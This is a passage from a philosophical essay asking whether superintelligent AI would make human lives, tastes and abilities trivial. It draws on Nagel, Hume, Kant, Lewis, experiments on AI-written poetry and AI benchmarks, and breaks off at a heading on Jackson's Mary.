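The argument's last step is that a life matters less if it is trivial by comparison. Thomas Nagel (1971), in *The Absurd*, examined similar reasoning about the size of the universe and the shortness of life. He replies to the claim that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. If that is so, he argues, then nothing about the world in a million years matters now, including the fact that today's actions won't matter then. He adds that a longer life wouldn't help, because a life that is absurd when it lasts seventy years would be infinitely absurd if it lasted forever. The same reply works for intelligence,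 because if loving and working have no point for a human, it is hard to see how being a thousand times more intelligent would give them one.

Nagel also denies that every reason has to lead to some greater purpose. Nobody needs a further purpose to take aspirin for a headache or to stop a child from touching a hot stove. If each reason had to rest on a larger one, the larger one would need support too, and so on without end. He imagines people learning that other creatures had bred the human race for meat. Humans would then have a part in something larger, but it is not clear how this would make their lives meaningful to them. It is equally unclear how a part in a superintelligence's projects would do so, and people with no part in them would still have the same reasons to keep a child away from a hot stove.

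Nagel does think human life is absurd, but for another reason. People cannot help taking their lives seriously, yet they can also step back and see that seriousness as arbitrary. A mouse's life is not absurd, because the mouse cannot see that it is only a mouse. By this reasoning, a superintelligence that took its own aims seriously and could also step back from them would be absurd too. Nagel adds that stepping back shows only that people cannot justify their standards without relying on those same standards, not that human life fails to meet some higher one. They return to their lives with a touch of irony, which he thinks is no cause for agony. John Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, agrees with Nagel that scale makes little difference to meaning or value, though Kahane's paper made him hesitate somewhat.

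The outside view that Nagel describes is imaginary, but a superintelligence could actually observe human life, and it might have its own standards. People would then have to ask whether those standards had any authority over them, and the superintelligence's greater achievements would not settle that question. A fine concert next door doesn't make it pointless for a family to sing together, as long as the music doesn't drown them out.

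### Earlier demotions

Some writers take comfort from the fact that humans have lost a privileged place before. In *One of the Difficulties of Psycho-Analysis*, Freud (1917) listed the blows to human pride from Copernicus, Darwin and his own work. The essay is about why psychoanalysis puts people off emotionally, and Freud had a stake in the list because it let him attribute their resistance to wounded pride and place himself alongside Copernicus and Darwin.

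The story about Copernicus is also doubtful. Before him, the centre of the universe was not considered a place of honour. Kahane notes that Dante's *Inferno* puts Satan at the centre of the Earth, and therefore of the universe. Galileo presented his argument that the Earth moves as good news, because it meant that the Earth was not where the universe's refuse settled.

People can believe that far superior minds exist and still take their own lives seriously. As C. S. Lewis explains in *The Discarded Image*, medieval Christians believed that nine orders of angels, cleverer than humans, stood between humanity and God. They did not conclude that human life was trivial, since a peasant's choices could decide where her soul would spend eternity.

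But angels were easier to live with than a superintelligence would be. They did not compete with anyone for work or land, and most people never expected to meet one. Medieval Christians also believed that God cared about each of them, an assurance that a superintelligence does not provide.

Rüdiger Safranski, who locates human distinctiveness in spirit rather than intelligence, calls his 2026 book *Die vierte Kränkung* ("The Fourth Humiliation"). In Krone's *Safranski erklärt, warum KI den Menschen kränkt*, he says that people will soon have no chance against AI at mathematics or chess, and that machines should do the things they are better at. For him, the humiliation is discovering how mechanical parts of human mental life are, including the habit of repeating stock phrases. That discovery would be just as painful if machines never became more intelligent than people, so it is closer to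 the fear that human depth is unreal than to the fear that it is trivial.

According to Watson's *Wie wir die KI vermenschlichen und dabei uns selbst entwerten*, Safranski also warns that people may devalue themselves by adapting to machines and treating them as human. For example, someone who judges her letters to friends by how much they sound like a chatbot's has chosen a standard that the chatbot will always meet better than she does. Mint objects that Safranski assumes AI can never become conscious, which is presumptuous when people know so little about consciousness. The objection is fair, but a reply to the claim that being surpassed makes human life trivial doesn't need his assumption, because conscious machines would lower the human share of value without making any human life worse.

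Human pride recovered from the blows that Freud attributed to Copernicus, Darwin and himself. Those blows changed what people believed about the world but left the world as it was. The Earth, for example, was already moving before Copernicus wrote. An intelligence explosion would put new minds into the world, so that recovery is weak evidence of how people would fare afterwards.

### Technique, special status, replacement and the Copernican view

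In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), Tanya Klowden, who studies art, and the mathematician Terence Tao discuss what people might do if AI matched or exceeded experts in every practical respect. They describe three extreme responses and then propose their own.

People could respond to being surpassed by treating their work as only technique. A mathematician would manipulate symbols according to rules, and an artist would fill a client's order without asking whether the result was any good. It would make no difference whether a person or a machine had done the work. Klowden and Tao object that this approach gives no guidance on which questions to pursue or how to motivate students. It also avoids the question of significance, because the artist has stopped asking whether her work is worth doing.

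Another response is to hold that human thought is permanently special, and that a machine lacks true understanding however well it performs. Klowden and Tao warn that this may become a "god of the gaps" position. In theology, that phrase describes looking for God in whatever science has not yet explained, which means retreating whenever science advances. People once treated chess as a good measure of intelligence, but largely stopped when chess programs began to win. Klowden and Tao themselves described a gap that soon closed. In March 2026 they wrote that deep mathematical conjectures were still out of reach of a completely autonomous AI. In May, The Decoder reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946.

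The charge that being surpassed makes human life trivial is damaging to anyone who bases human worth on what machines cannot do. It partly applies to Safranski, because his list of what AI lacks includes creative imagination. But his list also includes suffering, which is not a skill, so even a machine that outperformed people at everything would not thereby show whether it suffers. The charge does not apply to Cora Diamond's view, because she doesn't base the importance of being human on any ability.

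Some AI enthusiasts expect machines to supersede all human thinking and accept this, which would make it pointless to discuss what human contributions are worth. The most extreme regard thinking as a tedious chore that people should hand over as soon as they can. Klowden and Tao answer that people might then lose the ability to control, or even understand, the machines that ran their civilization. People also still enjoy cooking at home in cities full of professional chefs, which counts against the enthusiasts' assumption that an activity is worth doing only for whoever does it best.

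Klowden and Tao call these positions "straw-man" extremes and look for a middle ground like that of chess players, who train with engines none of them can beat but still play against each other. Klowden and Tao suggest a Copernican view. People used to place human intelligence at the centre of the cognitive universe, and they are now discovering, or building, other "planets" of intelligence, none of which has to be the centre. The Earth has no special place in the universe, but people can still put its problems first while accepting that other planets would be just as important to their own inhabitants.

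### When the planets can affect each other

Comparing the machines to another flourishing planet answers the charge of triviality well. Another planet's flourishing would take nothing away from this one, just as the machines' 9,900 units take nothing away from the human 100. The comparison also fits Bernard Williams's view that human concerns don't need cosmic importance.

Unlike Earth and Venus, however, humans and AI have to share electricity. Klowden and Tao describe how data centres use large amounts of energy and water, which causes problems for people who live nearby. They also describe employers replacing skilled workers with AI, and young people losing the entry-level jobs where they used to start. Humans affect AI too, because today's models rely heavily on human writing and feedback.

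Comparing intelligences to planets also suggests that they are roughly equal. Klowden and Tao are writing about intelligences comparable in many ways to human intelligence, but a superintelligence would be far more powerful. Astronomers think that a body about the size of Mars once hit the young Earth and that the debris formed the Moon. The Copernican principle would not have comforted anyone living on Earth at the time, even though it was true.

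If people may put the Earth first because they live there, machines may put their own planet first for the same reason. In a conflict, the stronger side would probably get its way. Klowden and Tao do not rely on the Copernican view to prevent this, but argue separately that developers should keep AI centred on human needs and that it should benefit all or most people.

Such choices would barely change the human share of value. In the table, that share is 1.5% if the machines improve human lives and 0.6% if they take things people need. But the people themselves would have 150 units of value in the first case and 60 in the second.

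## Beauty: whether a superior mind's taste would overrule ours

A superintelligence might leave people their resources and their music, and still judge the music to be bad. A woman who has loved Chopin all her life can easily dismiss a neighbour who calls him sentimental, but she would find it harder to dismiss a critic that knew every piece ever written and had rarely been wrong about anything else. Whether she should defer to its judgment depends on what kind of property beauty is.

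### Three views of beauty

Some philosophers hold that things can be beautiful even if no one could ever see them. The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued for something close to this in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He imagines one world that contains everything people most admire on Earth, such as mountains, sunsets and the sea, combined in perfect proportion, and another that is the ugliest possible, a single heap of filth. No one has ever lived in either world, and no one ever can. Moore thinks it would still be better for the beautiful world to exist than the ugly one.

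Moore was answering Henry Sidgwick, whom he quotes at length. Sidgwick thought that no one would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature if no human being could ever contemplate it. He said that people who call beauty objective usually mean only that there is "some standard of beauty valid for all minds", not that beauty exists apart from every mind.

Anyone who pictures Moore's beautiful world is looking at it in imagination, so it is hard to leave out the observer he forbids. He also fills the ugly world with whatever is most disgusting "to us", but another species, such as the dung beetle, might like it. And the example concerns whether unseen beauty is worth having, which is a separate question from whether it exists. Someone could agree that the empty world is beautiful, meaning that people would love it if they saw it, and still deny that its existence does any good. Moore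 himself concedes much of this in a later chapter, *The Ideal*, where he says that unseen beauty has negligible value compared with being conscious of beauty.

If beauty is independent of observers, human taste could be entirely wrong. People once believed that the sun went round the Earth, and better astronomers corrected them. A better mind might similarly correct us about Chopin. Sidgwick's standard for all minds offers human taste little more protection, because those minds would include a superintelligence.

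On another view, beauty is response-dependent, which means that things are beautiful because of how certain observers would respond to them. Alex King, in *Response-Dependence and Aesthetic Theory*, compares beauty with colour. An apple is red, on this account, because people see it as red in normal conditions. Similarly, a joke is funny because it would amuse people, and a painting is beautiful because it would give them a certain kind of pleasure. People can still misjudge these qualities, as they can misjudge the colour of a car under a street lamp. Watkins and Shelley (2012), in *Response-Dependence about Aesthetic Value*, call this the dominant view of aesthetic value, though they question the reasons for its dominance, including the belief that only this view can explain why aesthetic value is so closely tied to human beings.

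Immanuel Kant started from what people do when they call something beautiful. A man who likes Canary wine doesn't mind if his friend dislikes it, but if he says that a building is beautiful, he expects her to agree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* explains, Kant thought that people who make such a judgement demand agreement from others, rather than just predict it. The man may know that most of his friends will hate the building and still think that they ought to like it.

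Kant's demand for agreement about beauty seems not to extend to machines, so their disagreement would not count against human taste. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), he says that beauty concerns beings who are both rational and animal. A pure spirit could recognize what is morally good, but beauty would not concern it. Neel Burton, in *What Kantian Aesthetics Reveals About Human Nature*, concludes that a computer might learn which patterns people find beautiful, and even write music that moves them, without ever experiencing beauty. If that is right, a machine's verdict would be a prediction of human taste rather than a competing judgment. This argument would be harder to apply to a machine that had feelings.

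### The argument from better judges

The Scottish philosopher David Hume supplied the main premise for overruling human taste in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He describes a philosophy that holds everyone's taste to be equally right, because a feeling of beauty represents nothing in the object and marks only a conformity between the object and "the organs or faculties of the mind" (reproduced in Liberty Fund's *David Hume on the Perception of Beauty*). This conflicts with the belief of almost everyone that some writers are better than others. Hume says that a man who ranked John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton would be as absurd as one who thought a molehill as high as the mountain of Tenerife.

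Hume's solution is to let good critics decide. King lists the five qualities Hume requires of them: delicacy of taste, practice, experience in comparing works, freedom from prejudice, and good sense. For Hume, their "joint verdict" is the true standard of taste and beauty.

According to the argument for overruling human taste, superintelligences would have these qualities to a higher degree than any human critic, so their verdicts would replace human ones.

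Much of the added premise is plausible. Hume illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote* about two men who taste a barrel of wine. One says it is good apart from a hint of leather, and the other complains of a hint of iron. The other drinkers laugh at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. A superintelligence could detect far fainter traces and compare a new mazurka with every mazurka on record. But it might not be free of prejudice, since a machine that learned from human writing could pick up human prejudices.

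The last step, from being a better critic to setting the standard for everyone, is weak. The two men were useful to the other drinkers because they had the same kind of tongue, only sharper. Hume says that certain qualities in objects are fitted by nature to produce certain feelings, and he bases the rules of art on what has pleased people in many countries and ages. The critics he describes are authorities on what humans enjoy when they pay close attention. A critic from another species might have a much finer palate and still be a poor guide to which wine people should buy.

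Hume also described disagreements that no critic can settle. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty, and he isn't mistaken at any of those ages. When two people's tastes differ because of how they are made, and neither is at fault, Hume thinks it is useless to look for a standard to decide between them. A superintelligence would probably differ from a human far more than a man of twenty differs from a man of fifty.

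Better judges can still overrule people in a more ordinary way. An expert friend might tell a man that the sunset painting over his sofa is sentimental, and show him how the painter used the same orange glow to cover every weak passage. If he looks again and likes it less, she has changed his mind by improving his own response. A machine critic might do this for far more of what people love.

Kant argues that nobody can make a judgement of taste by borrowing someone else's, so a person who learns that a superior mind disagrees with him would still have to look at the work again himself. Kant's example is a young poet whom neither the public nor his friends can talk out of thinking his poem beautiful. Years later, when practice has sharpened his judgement, he gives up the opinion of his own accord. Similarly, a person who throws out her Chopin recordings because a machine disapproves of them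 may be prudent or timid, but she has not discovered that the music is ugly.

### Music in a thousand voices

Suppose a superintelligence writes a piece for a thousand voices, each singing its own melody at the same time. Other machines follow all the melodies and appear delighted, but people hear a roar. Listeners don't follow every melody in the forty-voice motet Thomas Tallis wrote in about 1570 either, but they love it because they can hear groups of voices answer one another and then join together, which they can't hear in the thousand-voice piece.

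Moore describes a man in a similar position, who hears every note of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony but notices none of the melodic or harmonic relations between them. In Moore's view, the symphony is beautiful, but the man doesn't hear what makes it so. Anyone who believes that beauty is independent of observers could likewise say that the thousand-voice piece might be the most beautiful music ever written, even if people could hear none of its beauty.

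If machines enjoyed beauty that humans could not perceive, that would show a limitation in human taste, but it would not count against Chopin's mazurkas. A dog enjoys smells that its owner cannot detect, and this does not make the owner's roses smell any worse. To overrule human taste, the machines would have to find the mazurkas bad, for example because they grasped everything in them at once and were bored.

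Boredom of that kind is sometimes a good reason to think less of something. A child loves noughts and crosses until she notices that two careful players always draw. She loses interest because she has learned something about the game, not because anyone has altered her brain. If a machine could explain a mazurka to patient human listeners and they all stopped enjoying it, they would have some reason to think less of it. But understanding a piece doesn't usually have this effect. Many musicians can name every chord in a Bach chorale and love it as much as ever. If only minds that could follow a thousand voices found the mazurka boring, their boredom would mostly reflect how those minds work rather than a fault in the music.

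### Tying beauty to the responses people actually have

A response-dependent view has to say whose responses count. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999; first published 1989), the philosopher David Lewis proposed that values are whatever we would be inclined to value under ideal conditions. He thought such a theory must answer several questions, including who "we" are.

His theory also has to deal with the fact that people might have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze above everything else, as Lewis says in a passage quoted in *Why Response-Dependence Theories of Morality Are False* (Koons, 2003). It seems wrong to say that seasickness would then have been a value. One response is to *rigidify* the definition by tying it to the dispositions people actually have, so that it stays the same even if those dispositions change.

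The difference matters a great deal for beauty after an intelligence explosion. Under a non-rigidified definition, a thing is beautiful if whatever judges exist would delight in it, whereas under a rigidified one, it is beautiful if judges with our actual dispositions, suitably placed, would delight in it. If a machine altered every human brain overnight so that everyone loved the whine of a dentist's drill and could not bear Chopin, the first definition would imply that the drill had become beautiful and Chopin's music had stopped being so. Under the second, Chopin's music would be as beautiful as before, but people would have lost the ability to hear its beauty. The same would hold if machines replaced people altogether and preferred the drill.

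In *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, Vallentyne (1995) explains rigidifying by analogy with water. People pick out water as the clear liquid they drink and find in rivers, but what they pick out is H₂O. If some other clear liquid filled the rivers one day, it would not be water. Similarly, human delight can pick out certain features of a melody, which the melody keeps even if nobody delights in them any more.

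A rigidified definition of beauty, which fixes the standard to our actual responses, therefore blocks the argument that better judges could overrule us. When a woman calls Chopin's music beautiful, she is talking about how it strikes listeners like her who hear it properly, so a superintelligence that finds it dull does not contradict her.

It could still correct her on other grounds. Vallentyne argues that a rigidified account is really a form of objectivism, because it identifies the property with whatever features evoke the response. He is writing about moral wrongness, but the same reasoning applies to beauty. A machine that had worked out which features people respond to could recognize beauty without feeling anything. It would be an expert on human taste, though it could not change what that taste is about. It might predict, for example, that a piece the audience booed at its premiere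 would be loved within thirty years, or that a current favourite will bore everyone after ten hearings.

### Whether this makes beauty parochial

The reply from rigidified concepts can look like a trick with words, because a machine could tie its own word for beauty to its own dispositions, and then humans and the machine would both be right by definition. The worry is that human taste is an accident of evolution, and defining "beautiful" by that taste doesn't make it less accidental. Lewis had similar doubts, writing that rigidifying seemed "more to hinder the expression of our worry than to make it go away". He also admitted that his theory came "too close for comfort" to making values depend on how people happen to be disposed.

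The standard has a local origin, but facts that depend on a particular kind of creature can still be real. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs in amounts that do people no harm. That effect is real, and a cleverer animal could not overrule it by eating some safely. The standard also applies beyond human life. It implies that mountains were beautiful before there was anyone to see them, and that a machine's music would be beautiful if people loved it.

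A superintelligence's taste would be no less parochial than ours. What it enjoyed would depend on how its makers had built and trained it, just as what humans enjoy depends on evolution and upbringing. Greater intelligence might let it notice more in a piece of music, but noticing a pattern is different from enjoying it. A judge with no dispositions at all would have no reason to prefer one sound to another.

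This answer shows that a machine's taste doesn't automatically replace human taste, but it can't show that human taste is better. Nor does it settle whether a woman should accept an operation that would let her follow a thousand voices. The definition is unclear about this case. If the operation only improves her memory, she may count as the same judge, more suitably placed, and the thousand-voice piece may then be beautiful in the ordinary human sense. If it gives her new likes and dislikes, she has become a different judge. In practice, an operation might both improve her memory and change her tastes.

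Humans are also disposed to change. People who hate a new style on first hearing sometimes love it after a year, and they often value a book because it altered how they saw things. King argues that art's power to change people's perspectives is a problem even for response-dependent theories of art. A theory that preserved human taste exactly as it is now would leave out something people want from art, so "our actual dispositions" should include the ways people learn.

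Another difficulty is that people disagree. Koons calls it a myth that everyone has the same innocent dispositions, untouched by upbringing, which would give the same verdict under ideal conditions. He concludes that such theories fail for morality, where people assume that a dispute has one right answer. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this failure to converge a recurring problem for theories like Lewis's.

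Disagreement among judges is less damaging for beauty, where many people already accept that some disputes have no right answer. Vallentyne allows for actions that are neither permissible nor impermissible, because the relevant judges disagree about them. The equivalent category for beauty could be much larger. Someone who grew up with Javanese gamelan and someone who grew up with Chopin might both be good judges and never agree about a particular piece, even if they agree that a dentist's drill sounds unpleasant.

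King points out that a great many normal people in normal conditions might be wrong about what is beautiful. To allow for this, some philosophers say that a painting is beautiful if pleasure is a *fitting* response to it, whether or not people would feel any. If facts about fittingness go beyond anything humans could come to feel, a superintelligence might know them better than we do, and the argument from better judges could apply again. But then someone has to explain what those facts consist in, and one of the main attractions of response-dependent views was that they avoided mysterious facts of this kind.

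### What happens when people know who made the work

People care where a piece of music came from as well as how it sounds, as Hofstadter did when he learned that a program had written the mazurka. Kant tells a story about an innkeeper whose guests wanted to hear a nightingale, but there was none nearby, so he hid a boy in the bushes to imitate one with a reed. Kant says that once people discover such a trick, no one can bear to listen for long, although the song is as charming as before. Researchers have since run much the same test with AI.

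In "AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably" (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery gave each of 1,634 people ten poems, five by a well-known poet and five that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in that poet's style. The readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance. In a second experiment, with 696 people, readers rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. But readers who were told that a poem was by AI rated it lower than readers who believed that a person had written it.

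These readers were not experts, and Porter and Machery suspect that they liked the AI poems because the poems were easier to understand. Hume would have wanted practised critics, and *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon, used some. The researchers asked writers with graduate training, and several AI models, to imitate fifty award-winning authors in short passages. Then 159 expert and lay readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who had written them. When the models had only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing (the odds ratio for quality was 0.13, where 1 means no preference and a lower number favours the humans). After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the machine's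 writing, with an odds ratio of 1.87. The result concerns short imitations, so it doesn't show that the machine could write a good novel of its own. Today's models are much stronger than those in either study.

Wouter Haverals and Meredith Martin separated the effect of labelling a text as human or AI from the effect of its words in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025). They used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a French book that retells one trivial incident in many styles, and versions by the AI model GPT-4. Some of their 556 human judges saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels. The judges favoured texts labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points, a fairly small effect (Cohen's *h* = 0.28). Thirteen AI models doing the same task favoured the human label by 34.3 points (*h* = 0.70).

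So the machine critics were more biased than the human ones, at least about this. They may have learned the bias from human writing and amplified it. A superintelligence might not have this bias, but the result is a reason not to assume that a machine judge is neutral just because it is a machine.

In the largest set of experiments, people rated creative writing about 6% lower on average when they learned that AI had produced it. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Robert Seamans report the results in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which covers sixteen experiments with about 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. The penalty was modest, but it persisted when the researchers varied the kind of writing and how they described the AI's part in it.

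### Origin and effort as parts of aesthetic value

The experiments show that a label changes people's ratings, but they don't show whether it should. Part of the effect must be bias, because a poem's rhythm is in its words, and a reader who finds the rhythm clumsier after learning that a machine wrote the poem is mistaken.

Other judgements are reasonably about the maker. A bride may be moved by her father's wedding speech and then learn that a chatbot wrote all of it. The words are just as graceful, but she had mistaken them for her father's attempt to say what she meant to him.

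Moore's account of appreciation helps explain her disappointment. He thinks enjoying beautiful qualities is good even when the thing enjoyed is imaginary, as in a novel. But if someone believes the object is real, the whole experience is more valuable if the belief is true and less valuable if it is false. A listener who thinks a mazurka expresses a composer's homesickness, when a program assembled it, still enjoys real musical qualities, but her experience is worse in one respect than if she were right. It would also be worse than that of a listener who knew about the program and enjoyed the piece anyway.

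Effort is a weaker candidate than origin. *The Effort Heuristic* (Kruger et al., 2004) found that people rated a poem more highly if they believed the poet had spent eighteen hours on it rather than four. People often use effort as a clue to quality, which is sensible when they cannot judge quality directly. But it is a poor clue to the quality of machine work, because a machine can write a good poem in seconds. Effort matters for its own sake mainly when it expresses something, as when a grandfather with arthritis knits a slightly crooked scarf.

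An essay in Aeon on AI and the idea of the soul warns against falling back on the view that art is valuable because it expresses its maker's feelings, since this fits abstract painting badly, as well as films and video games that hundreds of people make together. A work's origin therefore accounts for only some of the value of some works. A superior critic could hardly overrule that part. It might find Chopin's mazurkas simple, but they would still be the work of a man who left Poland at twenty and never went back.

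### Whether a machine successor would make art

Superior minds might have no taste in art at all. In his 2023 essay *After Interregnum, Indra's Net*, Kanad Chakrabarti asks whether there could be a "Good Successor", a superintelligence that would be an acceptable heir to humanity, and whether it would make and enjoy art. He assumes a universe containing only industrial production and economic optimization would have little value, and proposes that art could make it more valuable.

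Several reasons people make art would not apply to such a successor. Chakrabarti mentions theories that art helped human ancestors attract mates, bond with their group and pass on what they knew. A superintelligence would not reproduce sexually, and it probably wouldn't have a long childhood in which to learn from its elders. If it were a single mind, it might have nobody to communicate with. If there were many such minds, they might read each other's code, and then they would have little use for ambiguity, which is part of what people enjoy in poems.

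Chakrabarti also considers why a superintelligence might create anyway. It might simulate the people who built it, much as people visit museums. It might make things for aliens it hoped to meet, or simply because some equivalent of pleasure drove it to. He points out that evolution often puts old tools to new uses, and that art has already served religion, trade and philosophy. He suspects that the human liking for making things without a purpose may well carry over to superintelligence, though he says his main message is extreme uncertainty.

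His reasons against are stronger than his reasons for. Art gained new evolutionary uses among creatures who already enjoyed it, and a machine might not start with that enjoyment. Simulating one's ancestors could be research, and a gift to aliens could be diplomacy. A better reason for hope is that today's models learn from an enormous amount of human art and writing about art. A successor developed from them might inherit some human taste, as the models in Haverals and Martin's experiment seem to have inherited a human prejudice, though a machine can learn to predict what people admire without admiring it.

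The Aeon essay is more concerned with how machines could harm taste while people are still here. If each person consumes only art that an AI has fitted to her preferences, people will stop belonging to communities in which they question and deepen one another's taste, even if no superior critic rejects anything. A woman could have endless new mazurkas, each exactly to her liking, and know nobody else who had heard them. When she called one beautiful, she would have no one from whom to demand the agreement Kant describes.

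## Whether human functioning can be fully measured or explained

An AI that composes mazurkas for one woman needs a measure of what she likes, such as how often she listens to a piece to the end. But this leaves out why she finishes a piece, which may be because it moves her or because she is washing up and her hands are too wet to turn it off. Many people who doubt that machines could make human life insubstantial make a similar point about intelligence. They say no score or theory captures a person, so a machine could beat people on every test without surpassing them in everything that matters.

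This reply claims that intelligence tests leave out much of what people do. It also claims that a functional account, which describes a mind only by what it can do, could never explain a person, even if it covered every human ability. Better tests would weaken only the first claim.

### What an IQ score records

The French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first practical intelligence test in 1905, to find schoolchildren in Paris who needed extra help. Modern tests ask people to define words, complete patterns, repeat lists of digits backwards and match symbols against the clock. Psychologists compare each person's results with those of others the same age. They set the average at 100 and adjust the scale so that about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A score of 130 means someone did better than about 98% of her age group.

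An IQ score is a person's rank within a population, not an amount of intelligence. Someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70, just as the runner who finishes fifth is not twice as fast as the one who finishes tenth. An IQ of several thousand, which people sometimes imagine a superintelligence having, would be meaningless because it corresponds to no rank in any population.

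IQ tests are informative because people who do well on one part tend to do well on the others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a general factor in intelligence. IQ scores also predict, imperfectly, how well people will do at school and at work. But these findings are about humans. A vocabulary test gives an examiner some idea of how well a child reasons, because children with large vocabularies tend to reason well. A machine that has read almost everything could have a large vocabulary without reasoning well.

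It is a mistake to treat an IQ score as a measure of the whole person. The test usually takes an hour or two, and someone else has chosen the problems, each of which has a right answer. The examiner does not learn whether the person would have chosen a worthwhile problem herself, worked on it for ten years, or known when to give up. The examiner also does not learn whether she is kind. These omissions are not a fault in the test, since nobody designed it to measure kindness and other tests cover some of the rest.

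### What benchmarks record about machines

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with agreed answers, to compare AI models. Humanity's Last Exam, one of the best known, has 2,500 expert-level questions on academic subjects. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) cites a warning from the exam's creators that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own or had general intelligence.

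The Sydney article goes further and contrasts AI with people, who have needs and goals, live in bodies and learn continuously from experience. It adds that for a language model, language is the intelligence and "there’s nothing underneath". No exam could establish that, because a model might pass or fail whether or not it has something underneath.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on easy questions instead. Researchers at Google wrote its 544 questions, which most people can answer without any expertise. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four, each built from one original. An original had to test a single ability, and at least one of five AI models had to get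 it wrong at least once in four tries. Failing it also had to look absurd for such an otherwise capable model.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and with repeated tries they could solve every family of closely related questions. But their average fell to 85.8% when a family counted only if the model succeeded consistently, across both repeated tries and the different versions of the question. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's best and reliable performance ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

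Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent tries has only about an 89% chance of being right on all four. People who sometimes miscount mugs would lose points in the same way. The researchers also chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so the scores do not measure how often models fail at everyday questions in general. According to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, the leading models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its release.

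Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with visual questions than with text. A person who can do research mathematics can almost always count mugs, but some models that are good at research mathematics count mugs unreliably. A machine's success at one task is therefore poor evidence that it will succeed at another. This matters for claims about an intelligence explosion because a machine can far surpass humans at mathematics without surpassing them at everything.

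Still, Kelly and colleagues found this with another test. They measured reliability, which the earlier benchmarks had left out, by counting right answers differently. Their results show that particular measures are incomplete, but not that people have abilities no test could record.

### When a measure replaces the value it stood for

An incomplete measure does more harm when people start to care about the measure itself. C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, discusses this as *value capture* in his book *Games: Agency as Art* (2020) and a later paper, "Value Capture". It happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number, and she starts using the simpler version to make decisions. For example, a man buys a fitness tracker because he wants to be healthy, and a year later he is pacing his kitchen at midnight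 to reach ten thousand steps. A student enters graduate school because she loves certain questions in philosophy, and leaves caring mainly about which journals publish her.

In value capture, a person's own goals change. This differs from ordinary cheating, in which a salesman who manipulates his figures to get a bonus still knows that he wants the money and not the figures.

Nguyen draws on the historian Theodore Porter to explain why institutions simplify values in this way. Numbers are easy to pass between people who know little about each other's work because they leave out the details that only an insider would understand. A teacher's paragraph about a pupil is more informative than a grade, but a head teacher cannot average three hundred paragraphs. The simplification is useful to the school, but a pupil who adopts the grade as her own goal loses out. She takes on a goal that suits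 the school's need to compare pupils, when she might have worked out for herself what she wanted from history lessons.

The wish to be intelligent can also replace a person's earlier values. Suppose a girl loves finding out how things work. Adults praise her for being clever, she does well on tests, and by thirty she mostly values being cleverer than other people. When a machine outscores her, she may feel that she has lost what she cared about, although she can still find out how things work. Some of the fear that human life will become trivial may come from substitutions like this, which happen before the machines arrive.

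Even given the risk of value capture, people should sometimes trust numbers over their unmeasured values. A surgeon who is sure that her patients do well may learn from their death rates that they do not. Nguyen is also enthusiastic about games, in which players adopt a very simple goal for an evening and then drop it. Such goals become harmful when people cannot drop them. Even if his account is right, what a measure leaves out may still be possible to explain. For example, someone could describe in detail why the man with the fitness tracker wanted to be healthy.

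### Nagel's bat

Thomas Nagel would say that even a test that recorded everything a person could do would leave something out. In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), he says that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. There is presumably something it is like to be a bat, which finds its way by shrieking and listening for echoes. A person can imagine hanging upside down in an attic and catching moths in her mouth, but she is then imagining what it would be like for *her* to behave as a bat does, and Nagel wants to know what it is like for the bat.

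Nagel thinks the difficulty comes from how science usually makes progress. To understand lightning, physicists set aside how it looks to human eyes and described it as an electrical discharge, which a Martian without eyes could understand too. This method works because lightning is something apart from the way it looks. Experience seems different, because how it appears to the creature having it is what needs explaining. Setting aside a bat's point of view takes us further from the bat's experience. Nagel also objects to functional accounts because they could be true of a robot that behaved exactly like a person but experienced nothing.

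Physicalists, who believe that everything, including the mind, is physical, reply that reading a description of a state does not put the reader into that state. Someone can read everything about pregnancy without becoming pregnant, and nobody concludes that biology cannot explain pregnancy. Similarly, a complete account of a bat's brain would not give the reader a bat's experience, but it might still include every fact. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett went further. He thought that if researchers knew everything a bat can detect, notice, ignore and prefer, they would know all there is to know about what its life is like.

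The reply about pregnancy explains why people would feel that something was missing even if physicalism were true. It is less convincing about particular questions, such as whether an echo seems to the bat more like a sound or a sight. This looks like a question about the bat, not the reader. Dennett could say that if no difference in the bat's brain or behaviour settles it, there may be no answer. Nagel concluded that nobody yet understands how physicalism could be true, not that it is false.

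### Jackson's Mary

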